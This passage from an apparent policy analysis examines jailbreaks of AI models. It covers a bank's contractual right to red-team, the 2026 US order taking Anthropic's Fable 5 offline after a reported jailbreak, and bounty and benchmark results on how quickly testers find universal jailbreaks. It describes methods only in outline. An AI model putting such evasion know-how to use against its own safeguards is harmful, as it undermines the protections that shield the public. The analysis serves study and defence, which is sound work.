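The bank would also like to test the assistant itself, and OpenAI encourages this. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that developers red-team their applications with inputs meant to break them. OpenAI's *Red teaming* describes a managed service for large customers and an open-source tool, Promptfoo, that anyone can use. Microsoft's *Safety evaluations transparency note* describes a similar tool, which uses a specially trained version of GPT-4o to attack the customer's application. It would be odd for OpenAI to recommend such tests and then punish them as "unsolicited safety testing".

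But OpenAI's business terms also forbid customers to bypass safeguards, with no exception for testing. The recommendation clearly covers tests of the parts the bank built, such as trying to make the assistant go off topic or reveal the bank's instructions. The bank's permission is less certain when testers try to get malware out of the assistant, because they are then mainly testing OpenAI's safeguards. In practice the two are hard to separate, because a tester who gets a refusal may not know whether it came from the bank's filter or OpenAI's model.

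The bank has a better argument for testing Claude than an outside researcher does, because Anthropic permits security testing of systems that a customer operates as well as those it owns. But Anthropic's specific rule on jailbreaking requires prior authorisation, so the bank should ask for it. AWS's ban on intentional circumvention is also broad enough to cover testing, because testers circumvent filters on purpose.

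Even if the lawyers are satisfied, two weeks of thorough testing could trigger OpenAI's seven-day procedure and shut down the live assistant. The bank should get written permission that names the dates, the accounts and the kinds of attack.

The bank's permission to test, and anything else it negotiates, belongs in an order form that both sides sign, because that form takes priority over the rest of the agreement. OpenAI treats any conditions in a customer's purchase order as void.

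### What the bank will probably get

Negotiated contracts are usually confidential, so the last column of this table is an estimate based on the standard terms.

| Request | What the bank can find already | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and date of tests | Providers' published reports on new models, including those California requires | A summary, but not the full prompts and results |
| Outside testers | The same reports | Perhaps more detail under an NDA |
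| Notice of serious jailbreaks | Researchers' publications and the news | No general promise |
| Repair deadlines | OpenAI's refusal to guarantee that it will correct defects | No |
| Notice of changed safeguards | Emails about changed policies, and some announcements | Perhaps for major changes |
| Permission to test | OpenAI's advice to red-team applications | Yes, within limits |

Some of these refusals would be reasonable. If a provider told thousands of customers how an unrepaired jailbreak worked, the method would soon leak. The bank could instead ask to be told when a serious flaw affects products like its own, how bad it is and what to do until the provider fixes it. The bank could then switch off a feature for a few days without seeing the jailbreak prompt.

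A fixed repair deadline is also difficult, since no provider can be sure of stopping a disguise by a set date without blocking many honest requests. A deadline for confirming a report and proposing a temporary measure is more realistic. If the provider misses it, the contract could let the bank leave without paying the rest of its minimum commitment.

If the provider doesn't give notice of changes, the bank can partly make up for this by doing its own checks. It can write a few hundred test requests, some harmless and some harmful but disguised, and run them every week with the provider's permission. If the assistant suddenly answers more of the disguised requests or refuses more of the harmless ones, the bank will know something has changed. These checks work only for disguises the bank has thought of, and a small company may not have the staff to run them.

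### Small customers and shared demands

The obvious objection is that a mid-sized bank has little bargaining power with a company that has billions in revenue. A small shop has even less and will usually accept the standard terms on a website. It can threaten to leave, but if the leading providers all offer similar terms, it has no better alternative.

Supporters reply that large public buyers can win better terms, which others can then copy. The US General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, approved its own version of OpenAI's agreement on 30 April 2026. OpenAI dropped the customer's indemnity and agreed not to reduce its services materially without the government's consent. Both sides must sign any material change to the contract. If OpenAI weakens security, the customer now has five days to leave from when it learns of the change, which closes the gap in the ordinary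 agreement.

This is a real improvement, but it does little for the bank. The federal agreement and its government addendum still give customers no right to adversarial-testing results and still ban bypassing safeguards. According to the addendum, OpenAI's usual terms conflicted with procurement law, so agencies seem to have got at least some of these changes because the law required them. A private bank can't rely on that law.

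One part of the federal contract requires the customer to report to OpenAI, the reverse of what the bank wants. Agencies that build applications in OpenAI's FedRAMP environment, which meets the government's security standards for cloud services, must moderate how people use those applications and notify OpenAI if they detect notable spikes in severe abuse. A matching duty for OpenAI to tell agencies about severe jailbreaks would be a modest addition.

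In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies buying language models to obtain the usage policy and a document describing the product (a model, system or data card). The aim was to check for political bias, but a provider's system card often covers jailbreak tests as well. Once a provider has written such a document for the government, it can easily give the bank a copy.

Shared standards may help small customers more, because these customers can ask for compliance with a known text without negotiating each clause. The closest to what the bank needs is the British government's code of practice on AI cybersecurity, published in January 2025, which ETSI, a European standards body, used as the basis for a technical standard. Under the code, developers must test models before release and should share the findings with the organisations that run the systems. The code is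 voluntary, and "should" makes sharing only a recommendation even for developers who follow it. The bank can make sharing a duty by adding that provision to its order form as a requirement.

The EU also has model contract clauses for public authorities that buy AI, updated in March 2025. The fuller version follows the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including resilience against attempts to exploit a system's weaknesses. The clauses are written for whole systems, such as software that ranks applicants for benefits, so the bank would have to adapt them to a general-purpose model.

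Banks have an advantage over most small customers because their supervisors already require certain contract terms. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, a contract with a technology supplier that supports a critical or important function must give the bank rights to inspect and audit, require the supplier to report developments that could seriously affect the service, and oblige it to take part in certain penetration tests. These terms aren't specific to jailbreaks, and an assistant that answers questions about card fees may not count as critical. If it does, the bank has a stronger argument than a simple request, because it can tell the provider that banks aren't allowed to sign without these terms.

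American bank regulators suggested in their 2023 guidance on suppliers that banks with weak bargaining power may do better by negotiating as a group. Twenty mid-sized banks, for example, could agree on one list of questions about adversarial testing and refuse to buy from a provider that won't answer. A provider might welcome this, since it would need to prepare only one set of answers.

For security audits, OpenAI and Anthropic have an auditor produce a report that many customers can read in confidence, rather than letting each customer send in its own inspectors. A yearly report on adversarial testing could take the same form, with the date, the kinds of disguise tried, the share that worked and the names of the outside testers. It would go out of date faster than a security audit, because providers change their models and attackers find new disguises, so customers would need updates after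 major releases.

### Where customers' interests differ from the public's

Even well-informed customers would not ask for everything the public needs. A bank, for example, wants to protect itself and its own customers. If someone jailbreaks the same model through a different product and writes malware that shuts down a hospital, the bank loses nothing, so it has no reason to pay more for a model that prevents this.

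Customers may even push for weaker safeguards. An assistant that refuses ordinary questions about fraud or debt annoys people every day, while a serious jailbreak may never happen. If a competitor's assistant blocks less, some customers will prefer it. A provider that listens only to its buyers may then reasonably conclude that its filters are too strict.

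## The case for letting governments stop a release

A bank that distrusts a model's safeguards can refuse to buy the model, but everyone else can still use it. Some people want governments to be able to stop or reverse a release when safeguards are the only thing keeping a dangerous ability from the public. They regard a disguised request that gets past those safeguards as a national security matter, and they don't think a government should have to wait for the provider to agree before acting.

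Anthropic's Mythos models are an example of what they have in mind. In April 2026 the company gave the first of them only to selected organisations, warning that it was too good at finding weaknesses in software to distribute more widely. About 200 firms had access by early June, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Anthropic then offered the public a model of the same class and relied on safeguards to block its most dangerous capabilities. If those safeguards failed completely, anyone with an account could use the capabilities that Anthropic had withheld from the public two months earlier.

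A government order can also take a model offline the same day, while a fine or a lawsuit takes months and a provider usually closes an account after the misuse. A provider loses revenue for every hour its model is offline, so it has a reason to judge a jailbreak minor.

### Voluntary testing and Executive Order 14409

The US government was already testing models before release, by agreement with their developers. Anthropic had worked with it on such tests for nearly two years. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Officials can learn about a model's risks from voluntary tests, but the tests alone don't give anyone the power to stop its release.

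On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It tells officials to develop a classified test of how good models are at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model they are working on qualifies, and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They can also choose those partners together with the government.

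All of this is voluntary. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This means only that the section itself creates no licensing power. It does not affect any power that officials have under other laws. The order also gives companies no rights they can enforce in court.

Another section of the order sets up a clearinghouse for federal agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to coordinate searches for software vulnerabilities, confirm any that are found and help distribute the fixes. These vulnerabilities are flaws in ordinary software, such as a hospital's record system, and AI models have become very good at finding them. The order doesn't mention jailbreaks, so it created no official channel for the report that reached Washington nine days later.

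### From release to shutdown, 9 to 12 June

Anthropic released two models on Tuesday 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 went to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5, which anyone could use, was the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards. If a classifier blocked a question about cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered it.

The US government, the UK AISI and several private organisations helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which reconstructs the next few days from sources on both sides, cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified the government of the release date several times and nobody had objected.

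On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and runs Claude for its cloud customers, so it had good reason to test the model and little obvious reason to want it withdrawn. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, one of them told Axios. A source at Anthropic said that in a call at 1 p.m., Washington time, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat". At 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

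Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give either model to any foreign national without a licence from his department. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times. The ban also applied to foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it shut down both models for everyone. Users lost Fable at about 10 p.m., but the company's older models stayed online.

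According to CNAS, this was the first time the US government had used export controls to restrict an AI model.

### Two accounts of the same Friday

Most of what the public knows comes from people with a stake in the dispute. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who still co-chairs a presidential council on science and technology, gave the fullest defence of the order in a post on 13 June. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* quotes his introduction, where he says the account is what he believes after talking to people inside and outside government, so it is partly second-hand. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". Anthropic's side comes from its public statements and from unnamed people close to it.

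| Disputed point | Account of Sacks and officials | Account of Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| The warning | A "highly credible trusted partner" had demonstrated a jailbreak, and officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw Fable | Officials demanded a withdrawal within 90 minutes and gave no details |
| Anthropic's response | It brushed off the concern and refused | It never refused to fix anything and was in touch with the White House within 15 minutes |
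| The jailbreak | It gave access to the cyber abilities of Mythos | It was narrow and exposed minor flaws that other models could also find |
| The order | A reluctant last resort | A misunderstanding, based on a standard that would stop almost all new releases |

The two sides agree that officials wanted Fable offline on Friday afternoon and that Anthropic left it running until the letter came. They disagree about whether the company knew enough to fix anything. By that evening Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and was arguing that the jailbreak was minor, but it is unclear from either account when the company first saw the evidence.

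Officials may have had another reason. A source told the news site Semafor that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, Tom's Hardware reports. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. If this suspicion influenced the decision, repairing Fable's classifier would not have addressed it.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

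Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the demonstration code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If those results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost no extra help.

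Outside specialists mostly agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report and concluded that the researchers had obtained the kind of help defenders need every day. She and dozens of other experts signed an open letter urging the government to "Free Fable", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

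Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who organised the letter, explained the difference between Fable and Mythos in an interview with Hendrix (2026), published as *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*. Mythos can work through an enormous program for hours, find many flaws and then write complete attacks that combine them. Amazon did not claim to have got Fable to do that.

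This evidence favours Anthropic, but much of it came through the company, which ran the comparison and gave Moussouris the report. Fox Business reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities, though it gives no technical details. The government has not published an assessment that would settle the matter.

CAISI was well placed to give its own view of Fable's safeguards. Its researchers tested them before and after the repair and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* repeats the phrase but also attributes it to the company. CAISI may not have been free to give its view publicly. Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*,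 reports that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the executive order.

If Anthropic described CAISI's opinion accurately, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that the department had treated as a threat to national security. But safeguards that are strong overall can still have a serious flaw, so the testers' opinion doesn't establish how bad this jailbreak was.

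The government's case is stronger if officials were worried about future jailbreaks. Johnson writes in *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* that the Amazon report convinced them that jailbreaks giving access to Fable's dangerous abilities were imminent. The researchers had found a way past the safeguards within days, so attackers with more time might well get further.

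But the same reasoning applies to other models. Anthropic believes that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks and that someone will probably find universal ones too. If any jailbreak justified a recall, no company could keep a leading model on sale. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Considering a model's abilities as well as its jailbreaks is sensible, but the administration had not published the bar, so other developers couldn't tell whether their next model would exceed it.

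### The return, and what Anthropic promised

After two weeks of talks, Lutnick partly lifted the controls on 26 June. Anthropic could again provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and its own foreign staff could use it. Fable remained restricted. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

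Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. This makes sense if verified access can substitute for safeguards, since officials knew who would use Mythos 5 but could not know who would use Fable.

The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique at some cost to honest users. Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Neither side has made clear how far the repair persuaded him and how far Anthropic's promises did. In its announcement, Anthropic committed itself to:

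- giving designated government partners early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models, with its own staff on hand to help with the tests
- investigating significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, telling the government about them and sharing the new safeguards so that officials can test them
- sending the government its reports on attackers before publication, and taking part in the clearinghouse
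- providing staff and computing power for joint research
- working with the government and other developers towards a voluntary standard for security and evaluation

The promise to report jailbreaks fills a gap in the state laws, since California doesn't require a developer to report a working jailbreak that has harmed nobody. But the promise applies only to Anthropic, which decides which jailbreaks are significant, and its announcement mentions no penalty for failing to report one.

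### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on the day Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for some users, it released the model only to a small group of government-approved partners. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the change "bad news" and said the government had requested it. The administration gave OpenAI the go-ahead for a broad launch on about 8 July. No official order forced the company to wait, but OpenAI had complained that such reviews were not sustainable, Axios reports.

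Meanwhile, officials were designing the voluntary framework that the executive order had called for. They presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies on 4 August, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Only participating companies would receive the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

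People briefed on the meetings described some of the framework's contents for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework applies to closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, which involves officials from several parts of the administration, the framework limits employees' access to the model and requires secure storage and detailed logs of who uses it.

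They encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. This is sensible for disguised requests, because a developer may add or adjust its classifiers shortly before launch. A jailbreak that works on an early version may therefore fail on the finished product, or one that fails early may work later.

The government has reasons to keep its test of cyber abilities secret. If it published the test, companies could train their models to score well on it, or deliberately badly, and attackers would learn which abilities worry officials most. These reasons don't apply to the basic procedure, because a company could know who makes the decision, how long it takes and how to challenge it without seeing any test questions.

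Secrecy may also discourage companies from volunteering. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports industry fears that firms outside the briefing won't agree to a review they know so little about. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* reports that Protect Democracy, a non-profit, has sued four federal agencies for the details.

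### Licensing in practice

The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but in the Lawfare analysis *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) describes the outcome as a de facto licensing system for AI models. Conner makes the argument more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

According to Conner, several steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models offline ten days after the president had disclaimed licensing. OpenAI, knowing this, then complied with a request to delay a launch and released the model broadly once the administration approved. A company in that position has a formal right to refuse, but using it would be a large risk.

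Two launches are a small sample, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate. The strongest support for Conner's view is that the administration official who spoke to Axios in June also said any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration. That is close to a licensing requirement, but without the published criteria, deadlines and appeals that normally come with one.

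Conner worries that a president could abuse this arrangement, for example by choosing one political party as a "trusted partner" with early access to a powerful model before an election, or by holding back one company's release while letting a favoured rival go ahead. These cases are hypothetical, but outsiders would have trouble detecting them because they have no published rule to compare a decision with.

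Critics on the political right share the concern about secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the result could be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything the Biden administration had produced. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) argues that keeping the framework secret is contrary to the rule of law.

### No published standard and little notice

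Stamos compared the Fable order with the grounding of an aircraft. When the Federal Aviation Administration grounds a Boeing plane, Boeing knows which rules apply, why the plane can't fly and what it must do before the plane can fly again. Anthropic, by contrast, had no written standard to meet.

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, raised many of the same points on 18 June in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked which tests had led to the decision, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether the company had seen the evidence and had a chance to respond. They also asked what would persuade the department to restore access, and who would decide. In August, five senators were still asking the administration for its standards and legal authority, according to the law firm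 Spencer Fane.

The lack of a standard also made it hard for the government to rebut the charge of revenge. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought limits on their military use (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Some observers saw the June order as further punishment. Sacks denied any connection, but Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the controls and linked them to the earlier dispute. If the department had applied a published test, it could have shown that Fable failed the test.

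Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. Peter Girnus, a security researcher whom Kahn quotes, said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". This explains why officials took the report seriously, but not why they needed to act before explaining their concern.

### A law made for exports

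Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which requires a single company to get a licence for a particular export and takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The government had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as exporting it to that person's home country.

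It is unclear whether a chatbot's answer counts as an export, since the user receives a reply but never gets the model's weights or source code. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside export rules, and held in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not the same as releasing it. The regulation that Lutnick cited is also about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, while the order applied to foreign nationals from every country.

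The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on a large number of another model's answers, so enough access might amount to a transfer of the technology. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that individual answers might also count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible. But in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members doubted the existing law covered it.

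A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Because the government has since lifted the controls, the judge may never have to decide whether they were lawful, and the department could try the same method again.

Even if the order was lawful, export controls are a poor fit for this problem. They restrict people by nationality, but a jailbreak works for anyone who knows it. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a British hospital could not. The order also locked out some of the employees who might have helped fix the model.

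Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the restrictions but wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Johnson reports that Padilla had called the Biden administration's proposed rules flawed and too complex, but at least predictable.

### A standing process for jailbreak reports

Amazon's findings reached the government through phone calls to senior officials. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA run a permanent process instead. They would receive reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce each jailbreak, try variations and test it on other companies' models. They would then judge how serious it is, inform the agencies that need to know and decide when it is safe to publish. The two agencies would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

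The response would depend on the risk. For a minor jailbreak, the developer might only need to block the technique. For a more serious one, it might have to fix its safeguards more broadly or limit access to people who have proved their identity. The most severe measure would be to cut off public access. The government could also help likely targets, such as power companies, strengthen their defences.

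In the Fable case, testing other models would have been more useful than a dispute between unnamed sources, because it would have addressed Anthropic's main argument. If CAISI had found that several weaker models could do the same work, officials would have had little reason to pull Fable from the market. If it had found that they couldn't, Anthropic would have had a much harder time calling the jailbreak minor.

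The tests would take time, and an attacker might use the jailbreak before testing is finished. In an urgent case, officials could ask for a temporary measure while they investigate, such as sending every cybersecurity question to an older model. This would inconvenience security professionals, but far less than losing the whole product.

The process would not give the government any new power over a company that refused to cooperate. CNAS presents it as a way to inform officials' decisions. The process would also need staff whose findings the public could trust, and that trust is hard to earn if CAISI can't publish its reviews.

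### A power with stated grounds

A statute could supply the missing authority. Anthropic objected to the June order, but its statement that evening supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A few days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed such a power for models that an outside assessment finds to pose unacceptable risks, along with protection against political favouritism. This position suits a company that would rather go before a judge than receive an unexplained letter, but it would also expose Anthropic to a much firmer power than the one it was resisting.

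Rozenshtein agrees that Congress should set the standards and the procedure if the federal government intends to switch models on and off. Conner wants any restriction to be temporary, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a right for Congress to overrule it. Members of Congress have introduced bills that would let the government block dangerous models, and the European Commission can already restrict or recall them.

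Disclosure is the hardest of these conditions to meet, because attackers could learn the jailbreak from a full explanation. The government could show the technical evidence to the company and the judge in confidence and publish only the general reason, for example that a technique lets untrained users attack power grids. A court could review an emergency order within days while the model stayed offline.

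No such law would help much once a developer has published a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. While Fable was offline, the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM 5.2, which Stamos described as close to Opus 4.8 on many coding tasks. The White House framework excludes open models, so the US government's efforts to control releases focus on closed ones, which their developers can still repair or withdraw.

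## Can a model be tested and repaired until it resists disguise?

People who favour bans, bug reports, testing laws, contracts or recalls all assume that tests show how well a model will resist attackers and that repairs last, but both assumptions are open to doubt. A model that has refused a disguised request a thousand times may answer the next version, and a repair that stops one technique may not stop a similar one. Most of the useful evidence dates from 2026 and comes from Anthropic's tests of its own products, from the UK AISI, and from FAR.AI, a non-profit research group.

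### Anthropic's classifier trials

Anthropic has published the longest record of this work, covering classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as one technique that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody succeeded. One report initially appeared successful because a software error let participants see a little more of each answer after the classifier had flagged it.

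That prototype also refused a lot of harmless questions. A later version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

In February 2025, Anthropic put a model with these classifiers online for a week and let anyone attack it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The safeguards held for five days. Then four people got through all eight, one of them with a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal, and the company paid out $55,000.

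The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also made no changes to the classifiers all week, although it would normally repair them when it noticed someone getting past them.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the older system judged questions and answers separately, so it could miss an answer that made sense only alongside its question. Their new classifiers read both together. To save money, the system monitors every conversation with a very cheap check called a probe and sends the most suspicious 5.5% to a larger classifier. The theorem about fast filters doesn't directly apply to the probe, because it concerns filters that read the prompt beforehand,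 while the probe reads the model's internal calculations as the model writes.

The group tested four designs in the same general way. A "high-risk flaw" is a technique that got usefully detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | High-risk flaws | Attempts | Flaws per million attempts | Real requests blocked | Computing cost (oldest = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
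| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 19 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Question and answer read together | 2 | 226,000 | 9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final system, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. Their one high-risk flaw took 30 hours to find.

Testers found too few flaws to confirm the apparent steady progress in the flaw rates. If the final system had been no better than the one before it, they would have expected to find 1.7 flaws in 198,000 attempts, so finding one is weak evidence of improvement. Even at the oldest system's rate, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. These estimates treat every attempt as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because one persistent tester may send thousands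 of similar requests. The fall in computing power required is much more certain, and it matters because a provider is more likely to keep a safeguard that uses less of it.

According to a footnote in the paper, nobody in the bounty programme found a technique that got the third system to answer all eight questions in nearly as much detail as an unprotected model. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. A bounty can therefore miss a universal jailbreak because the people who could have found it didn't take part.

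### Six hours for GPT-5.5

In February 2026, a month after Anthropic's results, UK AISI published an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Human testers did Anthropic's 1,736 hours of testing, so those hours are weak evidence of how well the same classifiers would resist this technique.

In April the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak within six hours, according to CNAS. The Decoder reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including tasks that take the model many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify how effective the final version was because of a configuration problem.

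The figures of 1,736 hours and six hours measure different things. Anthropic's 1,736 hours is the combined time of many people, most of whom found nothing, while six hours is how long one specialist team needed. The trials also covered different subjects: weapons in Anthropic's and hacking in the institute's.

The institute's own earlier results are a better comparison. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that the institute's testers had broken every leading model they tried, but the time they needed varied widely. They needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse and ten minutes to get other harmful content. For some models, the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours within half a year. By that standard, GPT-5.5 was fairly well defended for a model that specialists could break.

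Davies also compared models' general ability with their resistance to jailbreaks and found almost no relationship (R² of 0.097, so ability accounted for about a tenth of the variation). Providers can't expect models to become resistant just by becoming more capable. Davies attributes the gains to engineering work on the safeguards.

### Did anyone find a universal jailbreak in Fable 5?

When the US government forced Fable 5 offline, Anthropic said that no tester, including UK AISI, had found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of attempts. But CNAS, citing the model's system card, reports that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to long tasks in which the model works as an agent.

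Anthropic's and CNAS's accounts can both be true. Anthropic reserves the word "universal" for a method that gets past the safeguards very broadly and unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities. CNAS describes how long a task the institute's technique could keep working through, not how many kinds of task it covered. The most likely explanation is that the technique kept working through long sessions but only for a limited set of requests. Anthropic's definition leaves it some discretion, because its statement doesn't specify how wide the range must be. For GPT-5.5, by contrast, there was a list of requests, and the jailbreak worked on all of them.

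SC Media summarises other results from the card. In a public bounty, people made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and found two jailbreaks, each for one specific task. Anthropic also ran automated attacks of up to 400 turns, in which the attacker could go back and try again whenever the model blocked it. These succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8, the older model. Most of the tasks were simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server, and Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreaks on more realistic ones.

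Fable 5's safeguards were much better than its predecessor's, but a good team could still get something past them in an afternoon. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. Severity is different from universality, since a technique might work on many requests without giving attackers much they couldn't get elsewhere.

### FAR.AI's ranking of four models

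These results are hard to compare because each tester chose its own questions, attackers and pass mark. FAR.AI tried to fix this in July 2026 by running the same attacks on leading models from four companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and results. Barton-Cooper and Gleave based their complaint that companies test too little on this study, and Gleave runs FAR.AI.

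The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from published research and online forums. They generated 1,000 random combinations, and an experienced tester chose another 500. They tried these on 360 harmful requests, 72 each on chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. To save money, they dropped any combination that did badly on a small sample.

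A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in one subject. An answer counted as a success if three automated graders judged it usable, relevant and reasonably complete.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among the expert's 500 | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
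| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The dollar figures cover requests to the model at the provider's normal prices. They exclude the attacker's time and the cost of building FAR.AI's toolkit, so the $58 figure is useful for comparing models, not for estimating what a beginner would spend. Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would spend to find a first jailbreak in a particular subject. Outside biology, the estimates were $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. The models ranked in the same order under every set of assumptions they tried.

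The most worrying results came from the expert, who hadn't tailored their 500 combinations to any one model. More than three quarters of them were still universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5.

Both weak models did much better on biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for either. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 but none for its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3. The developer, SpaceXAI, can evidently strengthen safeguards in one area while leaving others vulnerable.

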